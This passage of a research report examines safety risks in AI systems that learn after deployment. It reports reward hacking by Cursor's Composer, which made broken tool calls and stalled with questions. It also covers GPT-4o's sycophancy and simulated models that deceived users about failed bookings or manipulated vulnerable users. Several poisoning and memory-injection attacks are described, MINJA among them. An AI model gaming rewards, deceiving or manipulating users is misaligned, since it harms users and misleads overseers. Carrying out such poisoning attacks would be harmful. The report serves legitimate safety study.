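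Records of past tasks can also lead a model to act unsafely. Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models records of past successes and failures in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and then a new case. The models often chose the action that had earned good feedback before, even where it harmed the user or the company. In one case, a medical agent offered reassurance and breathing exercises to someone who had been shot. On average, 71.8% of the answers were unsafe, compared with none when the models had no records. The researchers wrote the records to create a conflict between past feedback and safety, so the rate doesn't indicate how often this conflict would arise in practice.

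In another simulation, an agent handled 100 rounds of customer service. It was still behaving well at round 50, so a test at that point would have found nothing wrong. Sometime between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it was offering refunds far too readily.

One program redesigns an agent's working procedure to improve its coding results. After 20 rounds, it settled on a procedure that produces three answers and combines them into one. The share of malicious requests the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a request for malware is often the most harmful.

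The evidence on tools is weaker. Agents that wrote their own tools and reused them later acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, and the best of six models refused only 7.3% of outside software with hidden malicious code. The second figure is not evidence of change over time, because a model that can't spot malicious code has that weakness before it learns anything.

### Whether values could change in use

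A further argument is that continual learning could change not only particular behaviours, such as refusals and advice, but also a system's goals or values, meaning what it tends to pursue across many different situations. This could happen in several ways, and the evidence for them varies greatly.

The best-supported concern is that the developer no longer chooses the training data. Before release, a company can remove examples that teach bad habits and add ones that teach good habits. Once a system learns on the job, its examples and its measure of success come from the work itself. People who work in sales may become more manipulative, and people who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time. A system that learns from sales figures could likewise become more manipulative. Absolute Zero's decline and the refund agent are observed cases in which restraints faded or bad habits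 formed without a developer choosing this. The idea that months of real work would produce new and stable goals is conjecture.

Second, the system might revise its aims by reasoning about them. An agent on a long task has to reassess whether its subgoals are still worth pursuing, and it might do the same with its original instructions. It might also start treating its separate values as special cases of one simpler principle, as some people move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. Such a change could be an improvement, or it could justify something terrible. A learning system could store its conclusion and act on it later. This possibility is almost entirely conjecture, and researchers disagree about whether systems would question their highest-level instructions. The misaligned models observed so far don't settle the question, because researchers' training made them misaligned.

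Changes could also spread between copies. If many agents share a memory store or weight updates, a conclusion that one of them reaches can affect them all. Some systems already share information this way. For example, several coding agents may read the same instruction file, and Meta's Muse is allowed to pass on general lessons from individual users. Some researchers also argue that selection should favour goals that include influencing future copies, because such goals give a system a reason to pass them on. This has already happened indirectly in deployed chatbots, where some that had taken on a particular persona encouraged users to start it up in other chats and share prompts that recreate it. The known cases involve personas that value their own survival or replication, which fits the argument. The direct spread of goals through shared memory or weight updates is still conjecture.

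### Whether readable and limited updates would be enough

The most hopeful argument is that developers can choose how their systems learn. They can store what a system learns as text that people and monitoring software can read, limit how far the system may move from the tested version, and repeat some safety training each time before returning it to service. If these safer systems did most jobs well enough, companies would also have good reason not to release systems with unreadable, unlimited updates to the public.

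Chan notes that it is impractical for developers to repeat full safety training after every update, but Alssum and colleagues needed only a few hundred examples for replay, and Wang and colleagues needed even fewer to reverse emergent misalignment. Chan also suggests using replay or EWC to protect a core of values while the rest of the model changes, though she doesn't say how to tell which values belong in the core.

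Other attempts at repair recovered much less. When Shao and colleagues gave a self-trained Absolute Zero model extra safety training, its score on a safety test rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before self-training. This may be partly because they added the safety training afterwards, whereas Alssum and colleagues included safety examples during the new training. The models, data and tests also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

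Shao and colleagues told the agents to treat old records in memory as reference material and decide for themselves. This raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the feedback experiment, it cut unsafe answers from 71.8% to 51.4%. An operator can also delete the notes, but then loses anything useful the agent had learned. A strict limit on weight changes also sacrifices useful learning. In the one-weight example, holding *w* to 0.1 keeps the old error at 0.01, but 81% of the new error remains.

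Readable updates help when the problem is visible in the text. A reviewer who read a note saying that refunds earn high ratings could foresee the problem it might cause. The redesigned coding procedure was just as readable, but Shao and colleagues say it looked innocuous. They found the fault by testing the agent on malicious requests and then tracing how it had combined its answers.

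## Learning from users' reactions

The customer-service agent that became too generous with refunds had received a high rating for granting one. Companies also use reactions such as a thumbs-up or an accepted suggestion to train models that are already in use. These reactions cost almost nothing to collect and come from the people the product is meant to help. But they only record how someone responded at the time, so a model can earn better reactions without giving better help. Researchers call this reward hacking, when a model scores well on the measured objective without doing what the objective was meant to measure.

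### Cursor's five-hour cycle

The main documented case is Composer, a model that reads a programmer's files, runs commands and edits code inside Cursor's programming editor. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning on real use:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version, across billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes).
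2. It turns the responses into numerical rewards.
3. A training run adjusts all the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. The new version takes a set of automatic tests, including the company's own CursorBench.
5. If the tests show no significant loss of quality, Cursor releases the new version and starts collecting reactions to it.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor works this fast because reactions to an older version are a poor guide for changing the current one, which may behave differently. Training on old reactions is also more likely to reinforce a behaviour beyond the point where it helps.

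Cursor had already used the method on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

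0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

Cursor ran an A/B test for Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions and comparing the results. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. These are Cursor's own figures, and the company published them without a sample size or margin of error.

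### Two ways around a penalty

Jackson and colleagues also disclosed two cases of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to open files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failing by making an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. A real attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call scores nothing. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but ordinary training could produce them without any intention. Each failed attempt makes real attempts less likely on hard tasks, and no example makes broken calls less likely, so the share of broken calls grows. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, but does not explain how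 it found the problem.

The second case involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking too many questions worse than editing, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

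In both cases, avoiding the task earned a higher reward than trying and failing. Tab's reward is also zero for doing nothing, but that makes sense for Tab because a programmer loses little when it suggests nothing. If Composer avoids fixing a fault, the programmer who asked for the fix still needs it.

The second case also makes the reported gains harder to interpret. If a model avoids difficult edits, users will probably keep a larger share of the edits it does make, even if it has become less useful. Cursor does not say whether it ran the A/B test before or after correcting the reward, or whether the versions in the test attempted equally difficult edits.

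### Do real users expose cheating sooner?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, and there may be nothing else to reveal the cheating. Real users have work to finish and complain when the model gets in the way, so their complaints serve as bug reports for attempted hacks. If the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better.

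That last step is true by definition, but both of Cursor's failures happened because the reward did not capture what users wanted. Users were presumably annoyed by broken tool calls and needless questions. The training system threw away the examples with broken calls, and its reward did not adequately penalise the questions. Cursor's staff caught the needless questions by watching for changes in behaviour, which they could also have done in a simulation.

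Cursor's view that simulations have a weakness of their own has some support. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake environment and try tricks there to raise its reward. Training on real work avoids this. Even so, OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that simulations gave useful estimates of how often a model would misbehave after release. It compared simulated and real use for four releases in the GPT-5 series, and for GPT-5.4 the researchers made their predictions before seeing the outcome. The main remaining difficulty was imitating tools realistically, which a coding agent's simulation also depends on.

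Meta's experience with chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger supports part of Cursor's argument. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these chatbots, eight of them released after the public launch in July 2024. Meta trained them with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, an unusually high result. But a week-long A/B test with real users exposed a failure that the reward model had missed: Meta's measure of how much active users engaged fell by 2.9%.

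Meta could have seen a warning before the test, because the same reward model preferred version 12 only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testers. Meta now treats a large gap between the two scores as a danger sign and aims to keep the preference rate below 65%, ideally around 60%. The next three versions stayed within this limit and engagement rose again. However, the A/B test could reveal a problem only if engagement fell. A version that kept people chatting by making them dependent on it would have looked like an improvement.

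Real users expose cheating best when they can quickly tell good work from bad. A programmer can run the code, and Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. But an edit with a security flaw may stay in the code for months before anyone notices the flaw, and until then it counts as a success. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result rather than a single edit.

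### When a prediction changes the outcome

A learning system can also go wrong without any cheating, because its behaviour affects the data it learns from next. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of such feedback loops. One of its examples is a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers who seem likely to default. The bank's prediction can then help cause a default, because the higher payments make one more likely.

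Let *t* be the default rate that the bank's model predicts. Suppose the actual rate is then *m* + *et*, where *m* is the part that does not depend on the prediction and *e* is the strength of the prediction's influence. If the bank retrains the model to minimise squared error, the new prediction is the average it has just observed:

next *t* = *m* + *et*

The prediction stops changing when *t* = *m* + *et*, which gives

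*t* = *m*/(1 − *e*)

Each retraining multiplies the distance from this value by *e*. If *e* is between −1 and 1, the distance shrinks and the model settles. If *e* is above 1, the distance grows and the predictions run away. With *m* = 4% and a first prediction of 4%:

| Retraining | Prediction if *e* = 0.5 | Prediction if *e* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 14.6% |
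| 3 | 7.5% | 21.5% |
| 4 | 7.75% | 29.8% |
| Eventually | 8.0% | no stable value above zero |

With *e* = 1.2, the formula's result passes 100% at the ninth retraining, so something else would have to stop the increase before then, such as the bank ending its lending. A bank waits months to learn who defaults, but a model retrained every five hours would complete nine rounds in less than two days.

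If *e* is negative, people react against the prediction, as drivers do when they avoid a road because an app predicts a traffic jam. The predictions then swing above and below the stable value, and the swings grow if *e* is below −1. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme case with no stable value. If predicting a jam always clears the road and predicting a clear road always causes a jam, retraining alternates between the two predictions forever.

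They also proved a more general result. Let *ε* be the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. Let *β* limit how fast the gradient of the error can change, and let *γ* be the least curvature of the error. Retraining settles at a single stable point if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

For squared error in the bank example, *γ* and *β* are equal, so the limit is 1. If any of the theorem's conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Large neural networks do not meet the curvature condition, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a model like Composer. The theorem also assumes that the same model always has the same effect on people, but users gradually change their habits.

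Even when retraining settles, the result may be bad. At *e* = 0.5, the bank's model predicts that 8% of borrowers will default, and 8% do. Its average prediction is exactly right, but the default rate is twice what it would be without the model's influence. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a more extreme example, in which retraining converges on the model with the highest error once the model's effect on the data is included.

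A developer could instead train a system to take its own influence into account, but the system could then gain by making people's behaviour easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each 10 points added to the forecast add 2 points to the true chance. Retraining settles at 62.5%, where the forecast and the true chance agree. But a forecast of 66.7% has a lower average squared error, even though the true chance is then only 63.3%, because it makes the coin more predictable.

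### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, partly because of what the model had learned from users' approval. The update, released on 24 and 25 April, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or please a user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

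By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked useful on its own, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

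For example, suppose an honest answer scores 1 on the main reward and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 1. If the ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.90 to 0.68. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.75. OpenAI has not published its actual weightings and called its explanation an early assessment, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the ratings.

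OpenAI's automatic tests before release had generally given good results, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. An A/B test also suggested that users liked the new version. OpenAI's A/B tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, direct comparisons between answers, and usage. The test therefore partly repeated the signal used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in the test too. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

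After the withdrawal, OpenAI said that it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- allow problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, to block a release even when the A/B results are good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and consider letting volunteers try some updates early;
- give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback.

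The last change may be the hardest. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), most datasets of human preferences record what people like in the short term, so a model trained on them may not serve users' long-term interests. A company can collect a thumbs-up within seconds but may need months to find out whether someone regrets following the model's advice.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) helps explain why training on approval can increase sycophancy. It proves that sycophancy rises when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the answers with high rewards. For example, if 30% of a model's answers are sycophantic but 50% of its best-rewarded answers are, training that favours the best-rewarded answers will make the model more sycophantic. A developer can check for this before training by sampling answers from the current model and comparing these two percentages.

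Someone still has to recognise the sycophantic answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes stock phrases of agreement from a deeper form of sycophancy, in which the model argues for what the user already believes and leaves out evidence against it. A simple filter could catch the phrases but would miss a one-sided argument.

### Models that learned to manipulate some users

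The withdrawn version of GPT-4o was too agreeable with users in general, which made the problem easy to notice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) shows that a model can also learn to behave badly only towards the people who reward it for doing so.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the model held conversations, the simulated users gave it positive or negative feedback, and a training run made the approved kinds of answer more likely. The experiments covered four kinds of conversation:

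- In therapy-like chats, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, approved of encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to discourage the user from making it.
- In conversations about a risky decision, users who took the risk had a good experience and rated later answers more highly. The model learned to leave out the dangers.
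- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly even with extreme views.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion weights, also learned it.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore simulated mostly independent therapy users, who did not reward harmful encouragement, and a small share who were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when these vulnerable users made up just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when their descriptions did not directly call them gullible. This behaviour earns the most reward because each group approves of the answers it gets.

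One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix general safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Alssum and colleagues had preserved refusals with far fewer examples, but their models were not learning to treat two groups of users differently. In the therapy experiment, a model could behave well on the safety examples and still exploit the vulnerable users, because the examples did not cover those conversations.

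The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but not always. In the booking conversations, the model stopped lying that bookings had succeeded but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this subtler behaviour, and a real user might miss it too.

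Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language were also of little use, because models that had learned to manipulate often scored about the same on them as before training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference between the scores before and after training. The added safety examples improved some scores without making the therapy model safer, so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the remedy had worked.

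No real people took part, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected manipulation to be rewarded. The experiments therefore show that this kind of training can teach a model to single out vulnerable users, but not how often this happens in practice. Williams and colleagues argue that some real users give misleading feedback because they like validation, judge too early or can't see what the model has done, and that a few may reward harmful answers on purpose.

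Meta has since tested similar signals on real users, though it did not look for targeted manipulation. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Meta trained a model partly to earn "love" reactions. These rose by 28% in live tests, but the training also led to reward hacking. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie and colleagues found users' reactions noisy even after heavy filtering. The team relied mainly on trained reviewers' judgements and used predicted thumbs-ups only to help select training examples. Reviewers are harder to exploit individually because a model usually has no information about them, whereas users' messages can reveal loneliness or a wish for approval.

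Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious answers from the conversations used in training, because a general test may not include the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. Usually only the developer has those conversations, so an outside evaluator who receives only the finished model cannot do this.

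## Attacks on systems that learn from what they are shown

In Williams and colleagues' simulations, a model learned harmful habits from users who were not trying to damage it. An attacker can cause the same kind of change deliberately by giving the system data or ratings chosen to teach it harmful habits. This attack, called poisoning, can affect both a system's weights and its stored memory.

### What the attacker can do

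Security engineers begin with a threat model, a description of possible attackers, their abilities and their aims. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) lists several parties that can each make a whole AI system misbehave by supplying it with hostile data: websites that provide training data, customers, the senders of emails and documents that users pass to the system, and outside services that the system consults.

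A gang that wants to poison a bank's fraud filter can submit purchases, but it can't edit the bank's records or decide which purchases count as fraud. It may account for only one purchase in 10,000. It can see whether a payment goes through, but not the score the filter assigned. The gang probably wants the filter to miss one particular kind of fraud. A different attacker might want the filter to fail more generally, for instance by raising so many false alarms that the bank turns it off.

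Relying on the attacker's ignorance is risky. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) apply Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. They also assume that the attacker knows the model's current state, because someone who can watch the same traffic can build a close copy. A defence that works under this assumption also works against less informed attackers, but an attack that needs this much knowledge may fail in practice.

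### Dragging an average

Kloft and Laskov studied a detector simple enough that they could calculate exactly how much an attacker can achieve. It turns each request to a web server into a point, so that similar requests lie close together. It keeps a running average of the points, accepts any new point within distance *r* of that average, and blocks the rest. It then updates the average to include each point it accepts.

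To make the detector accept a malicious request that lies 4*r* from the centre, an attacker has to move the centre 3*r* towards it. The most effective hostile point lies just inside the boundary, in the direction of the request. The detector accepts this point, the centre moves slightly, and the attacker can place the next point a little further out.

How far each point moves the centre depends on its weight in the average. If the average rests on 1,000 points and old data keep their full weight, the first hostile point moves the centre by *r*/1,001, the next by *r*/1,002, and so on. Adding these up shows that moving the centre by *D* radii takes about

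*n* × (e^*D* − 1)

hostile points, where *n* is the number of points at the start. If each new point instead has a fixed weight of 1/*n*, every hostile point moves the centre by *r*/*n*, and the attacker needs only

*n* × *D*

| Shift of the centre | Hostile points if old data keep full weight | Hostile points if each new point has a weight of 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2*r* | 6,389 | 2,000 |
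| 3*r* | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5*r* | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Giving old data full weight looks much safer, but it slows adaptation to legitimate change as well as to an attacker's data. If ordinary traffic moves by half of *r*, the average with fixed weights covers 90% of that distance after about 2,300 points. The average that gives old data full weight needs 9,000, or nine million once it has stored a million points.

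Kloft and Laskov also tested a rule that discards the stored point most similar to the new one, which should keep the data more varied. The rule gave little or no protection for data with many dimensions, such as web requests.

### When honest users pull back

The table assumes that the attacker sends all the traffic during the attack. Normally, honest points keep pulling the centre back. Let *v* be the attacker's share of the points and *D* the distance the centre has already moved, in radii. With fixed weights, an average step moves the centre outwards in proportion to *v* and back in proportion to (1 − *v*) × *D*. The two balance when

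*D* = *v*/(1 − *v*)

An attacker who sends 5% of the traffic can therefore expect to move the centre by no more than about 0.05*r*, however long the attack lasts. A shift of 3*r* would take more than 75% of the traffic.

This limit holds only while the detector keeps learning from honest requests. As the centre moves, some honest requests fall outside the boundary. The detector blocks them and no longer learns from them, which weakens the pull back towards the original centre. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a guard that stops learning and restores a safe version if the detector rejects too many honest requests. With the guard set at 0.5% and an attacker who sends 5% of the traffic, the limit is about 0.058*r*, only slightly more than before.

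They tested the theory on 2,950 real requests to a German research institute's web server and 20 kinds of attack from a standard security-testing toolkit. The malicious requests lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so small shifts were enough. According to the formula, an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the kind of attack. In a simulation of an attack predicted to need 15.2%, the attacker failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

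This might reassure the operator of a busy website, because an attacker would have to generate a lot of requests to make up 15% of its traffic. On a small site, the same share takes far fewer requests. An attacker could also try to trigger the guard on purpose to stop the detector from adapting, and the detector would then go out of date.

### Two early cases: SpamBayes and Tay

SpamBayes was an open-source spam filter that learned how often each word appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of its training messages could make the filter useless. The attacker sent emails containing a huge number of ordinary words. When the filter learned that these emails were spam, it began to treat the words as signs of spam.

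For example, suppose the word "meeting" appears in 100 of 5,000 legitimate emails and in 10 of 5,000 spam emails, so it is ten times as common in legitimate mail. If the attacker adds 100 spam emails that all contain it, the word appears in 110 of 5,100 spam emails, or 2.2%, compared with 2% of legitimate ones. The same 100 emails can do this to thousands of other words.

Nelson and colleagues also described an attack on a single future message, such as a rival company's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses words the message will contain and puts them into spam.

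One of their defences measured how much each new training message worsened the filter's results on messages already received, and rejected those that were clearly harmful. In their tests, it caught all the emails stuffed with ordinary words without rejecting normal mail. It failed against the attack on a single future message, because the check could only use messages that had already arrived.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a more famous case, but it is poor evidence about the poisoning of weights. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had led it to post racist and abusive messages. The company said some users had coordinated an attack that exploited a weakness it had overlooked. Some of the worst posts came from a function that repeated whatever a user told it to say, which requires no learning. Microsoft has not published enough to show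 whether the other posts came from changed weights, stored phrases or the conversation itself. The case does show that the public will attack a chatbot within hours.

### Adapting to each batch of inputs

Some image models adjust to the pictures they receive in use without being given correct answers, which researchers call test-time adaptation. This can help when, for example, fog changes every picture from a camera. A common method processes pictures in batches and compares each internal measurement with its average over the batch.

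An attacker who contributes pictures to a batch can therefore change the result for someone else's picture. Suppose a model recognises a stop sign when a picture's score is above the batch average. Another user's picture scores 5, and the average for the batch of 100 is 4. If the attacker replaces 10 of the other pictures with ones that score 20, the average rises to about 5.6 and the model no longer recognises the sign in the user's unaltered picture.

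*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu et al., 2023) showed that a small share of malicious pictures in a batch could make models misclassify the unaltered ones. The attack worked against six methods of adaptation. A frozen model that handles each picture separately does not have this weakness. If a method only recalculates averages, the damage ends with the batch. Other methods also update the model's weights, so the damage can last longer.

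Su and colleagues argued in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2025) that earlier tests had assumed unrealistically strong attackers, who might have full knowledge of the model and see honest users' pictures before choosing the malicious ones. Under more realistic conditions, existing adaptation methods were more robust than researchers had believed. Su and colleagues also developed an attack that didn't need the honest pictures, so some risk remained.

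### Poisoning what a model is meant to remember

Methods that prevent forgetting can also preserve harmful things a network has learned. In *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners through Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (2020), Umer, Dawson and Polikar tested elastic weight consolidation, which protects weights important to earlier tasks. A network learned a series of tasks with handwritten digits. The attacker added marked and mislabelled pictures to the training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a wrong answer.

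Poisoning as little as 1% of the data during only one task let the attacker make the network appear to have forgotten an earlier task, by adding the mark to test pictures from that earlier task. The network still handled unmarked pictures normally, so an ordinary test of forgetting would not have revealed the problem. Handwritten digits are a very simple case, but the method cannot distinguish weights that are important because of honest data from those that are important because of an attack.

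### Poisoning through ratings

Chatbot users normally can't add text to the model's training data, but they can rate its answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user could plant false information through these ratings.

Hillel and colleagues' simulated attacker asked the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then rated the false one highly whenever it appeared. The choice was random because the attacker has nothing to reward if the model never makes the false statement, and a reward changes little if the model always makes it. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced the false statement 43% of the time when asked to choose this way, so stronger models also follow such requests, though the researchers did not train GPT-5 on the ratings.

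Researchers trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of which came from the attacker. The attack promoted a false description of an invented animal called a wag. Before the attack, the model chose the false description in 5% of two-option questions. Afterwards it chose it in 51%, or 65% if the attacker had also included the question that other users would later ask. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

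For false financial news, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings rather than their share. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before poisoning.

This differs from Kloft and Laskov's detector, where the attacker's share of web requests limits the attack because every honest request pulls the detector's centre back. Most honest ratings of a chatbot concern other subjects, so they do little to correct a false claim about one company. In 2025, Souly and colleagues found something similar in the original training of language models, where the number of poisoned documents an attack needed stayed nearly constant as the models and their training data grew.

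The attack on facts was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words instead of choosing between two options. With 200 poisoned ratings, it reverted to its pre-attack answers. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, it repeated the false claim in only 16% of answers. Few real users would include the false answer in their question, as the two-option format does.

Insecure code was easier to plant. After 200 poisoned ratings, the model switched off an important security check in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming requests. It could already write the code both safely and unsafely, so the ratings only had to change which version it tended to produce. This matters for coding assistants such as Cursor's Composer, which learn partly from the edits that users keep, although Hillel and colleagues did not test a commercial product.

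Hillel and colleagues also repeated the attack involving the invented animal with another common training method. The reported effect was 11% on two-option questions and 5% in open-ended answers. This is much smaller than the main result, though they call it comparable. They tested no defences, and companies may already filter ratings in ways that would stop the attack.

### Planted memories

An attacker can also target an agent's long-term memory, from which the agent retrieves the records that most resemble a new request. A planted record can go unused for months, then enter the model's context when a user asks an ordinary question about a matching subject. The attacker does not have to be present at that point, and the answer looks ordinary to the user.

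*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could plant such records just by using the agent. The attack, MINJA, mixes a normal question with a false claim, for example that one patient's data are now stored under another patient's number. The agent accepts the claim and stores the question and its reasoning in memory. Over several questions, the attacker shortens the claim until the stored question looks normal but the reasoning beside it still swaps one patient's number for the other's.

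The attacker planted 98.2% of the intended records. Later questions from other users led to the wrong reasoning 76.8% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely:

| Agent and attack | Later questions that went wrong |
|---|---|
| Medical records, one patient's data swapped for another's | 57.0% |
| Medical records, one medicine swapped for another | 90.0% |
| Online shopping with GPT-4o, one product swapped for another | 98.9% |
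| Multiple-choice questions, answers shifted by four letters | 68.9% |

Performance on unrelated medical and shopping tasks fell by less than two percentage points, so few users would have noticed a problem.

These results depend on users sharing one memory. Dong and colleagues say that shared memory is common in agent systems and give ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example. That setting lets OpenAI train on a user's conversations, but it doesn't put one person's saved memories into another person's chats. If each user had a separate memory, the attacker would first have to take over the victim's account or find another way to alter the victim's memory.

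### How honest records compete with planted ones

Many tests start with a nearly empty memory, which helps the attacker. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated MINJA on a medical agent, using 50 versions of the attack. When the agent's memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against a small Llama model. When the memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to 6.67% and 0%.

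The attack also succeeded more often when the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, because the planted records were more likely to be among them. The success rate rose to 38% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for Llama. Retrieving more records to make an agent better informed may also make it easier to attack.

A planted record competes only with honest records that resemble the victim's question, so a million records about other patients may offer little protection to a newly admitted patient. The experiment by Sunil and colleagues therefore does not fully support their conclusion that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital with millions of records. In the experiments by Dong and colleagues, the honest records did not concern the targeted patient or medicine. Increasing the honest questions from 25 to 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 68.9% to 31.1% for swapped patients,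 but only from 95.6% to 88.9% for swapped medicines. Sunil and colleagues also tested only one pair of patients and retrieved records by similarity of spelling, whereas Dong and colleagues compared meanings.

Many memory systems also summarise or rewrite what they save. According to *MemPoison* (2026), this makes MINJA less effective, because a summary may leave out part of the misleading reasoning. But the paper also presents a new attack designed to survive the rewriting.

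### Attacks through email and web links

An attacker may not need to use the agent at all. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) studies assistants that read a user's email and calendar. In one example, an email falsely says that a colleague has a new address. The assistant saves the address, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, it sends the message to the attacker.

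The experiments covered 16 such scenarios, with five memory systems and four language models. Each assistant had first built up memories from a simulated working week. About 98% of the attacks got into memory, and about 60% changed what the assistant did later. The two systems that transformed information before saving it kept somewhat less of the hostile content.

Microsoft described similar attempts in real products in *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (February 2026). Companies had put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opened the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. The count doesn't show how often an assistant saved the instruction or changed its recommendations. Still, ordinary businesses without the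 skill of a criminal gang had begun trying to plant memories for marketing.

### How one record becomes many

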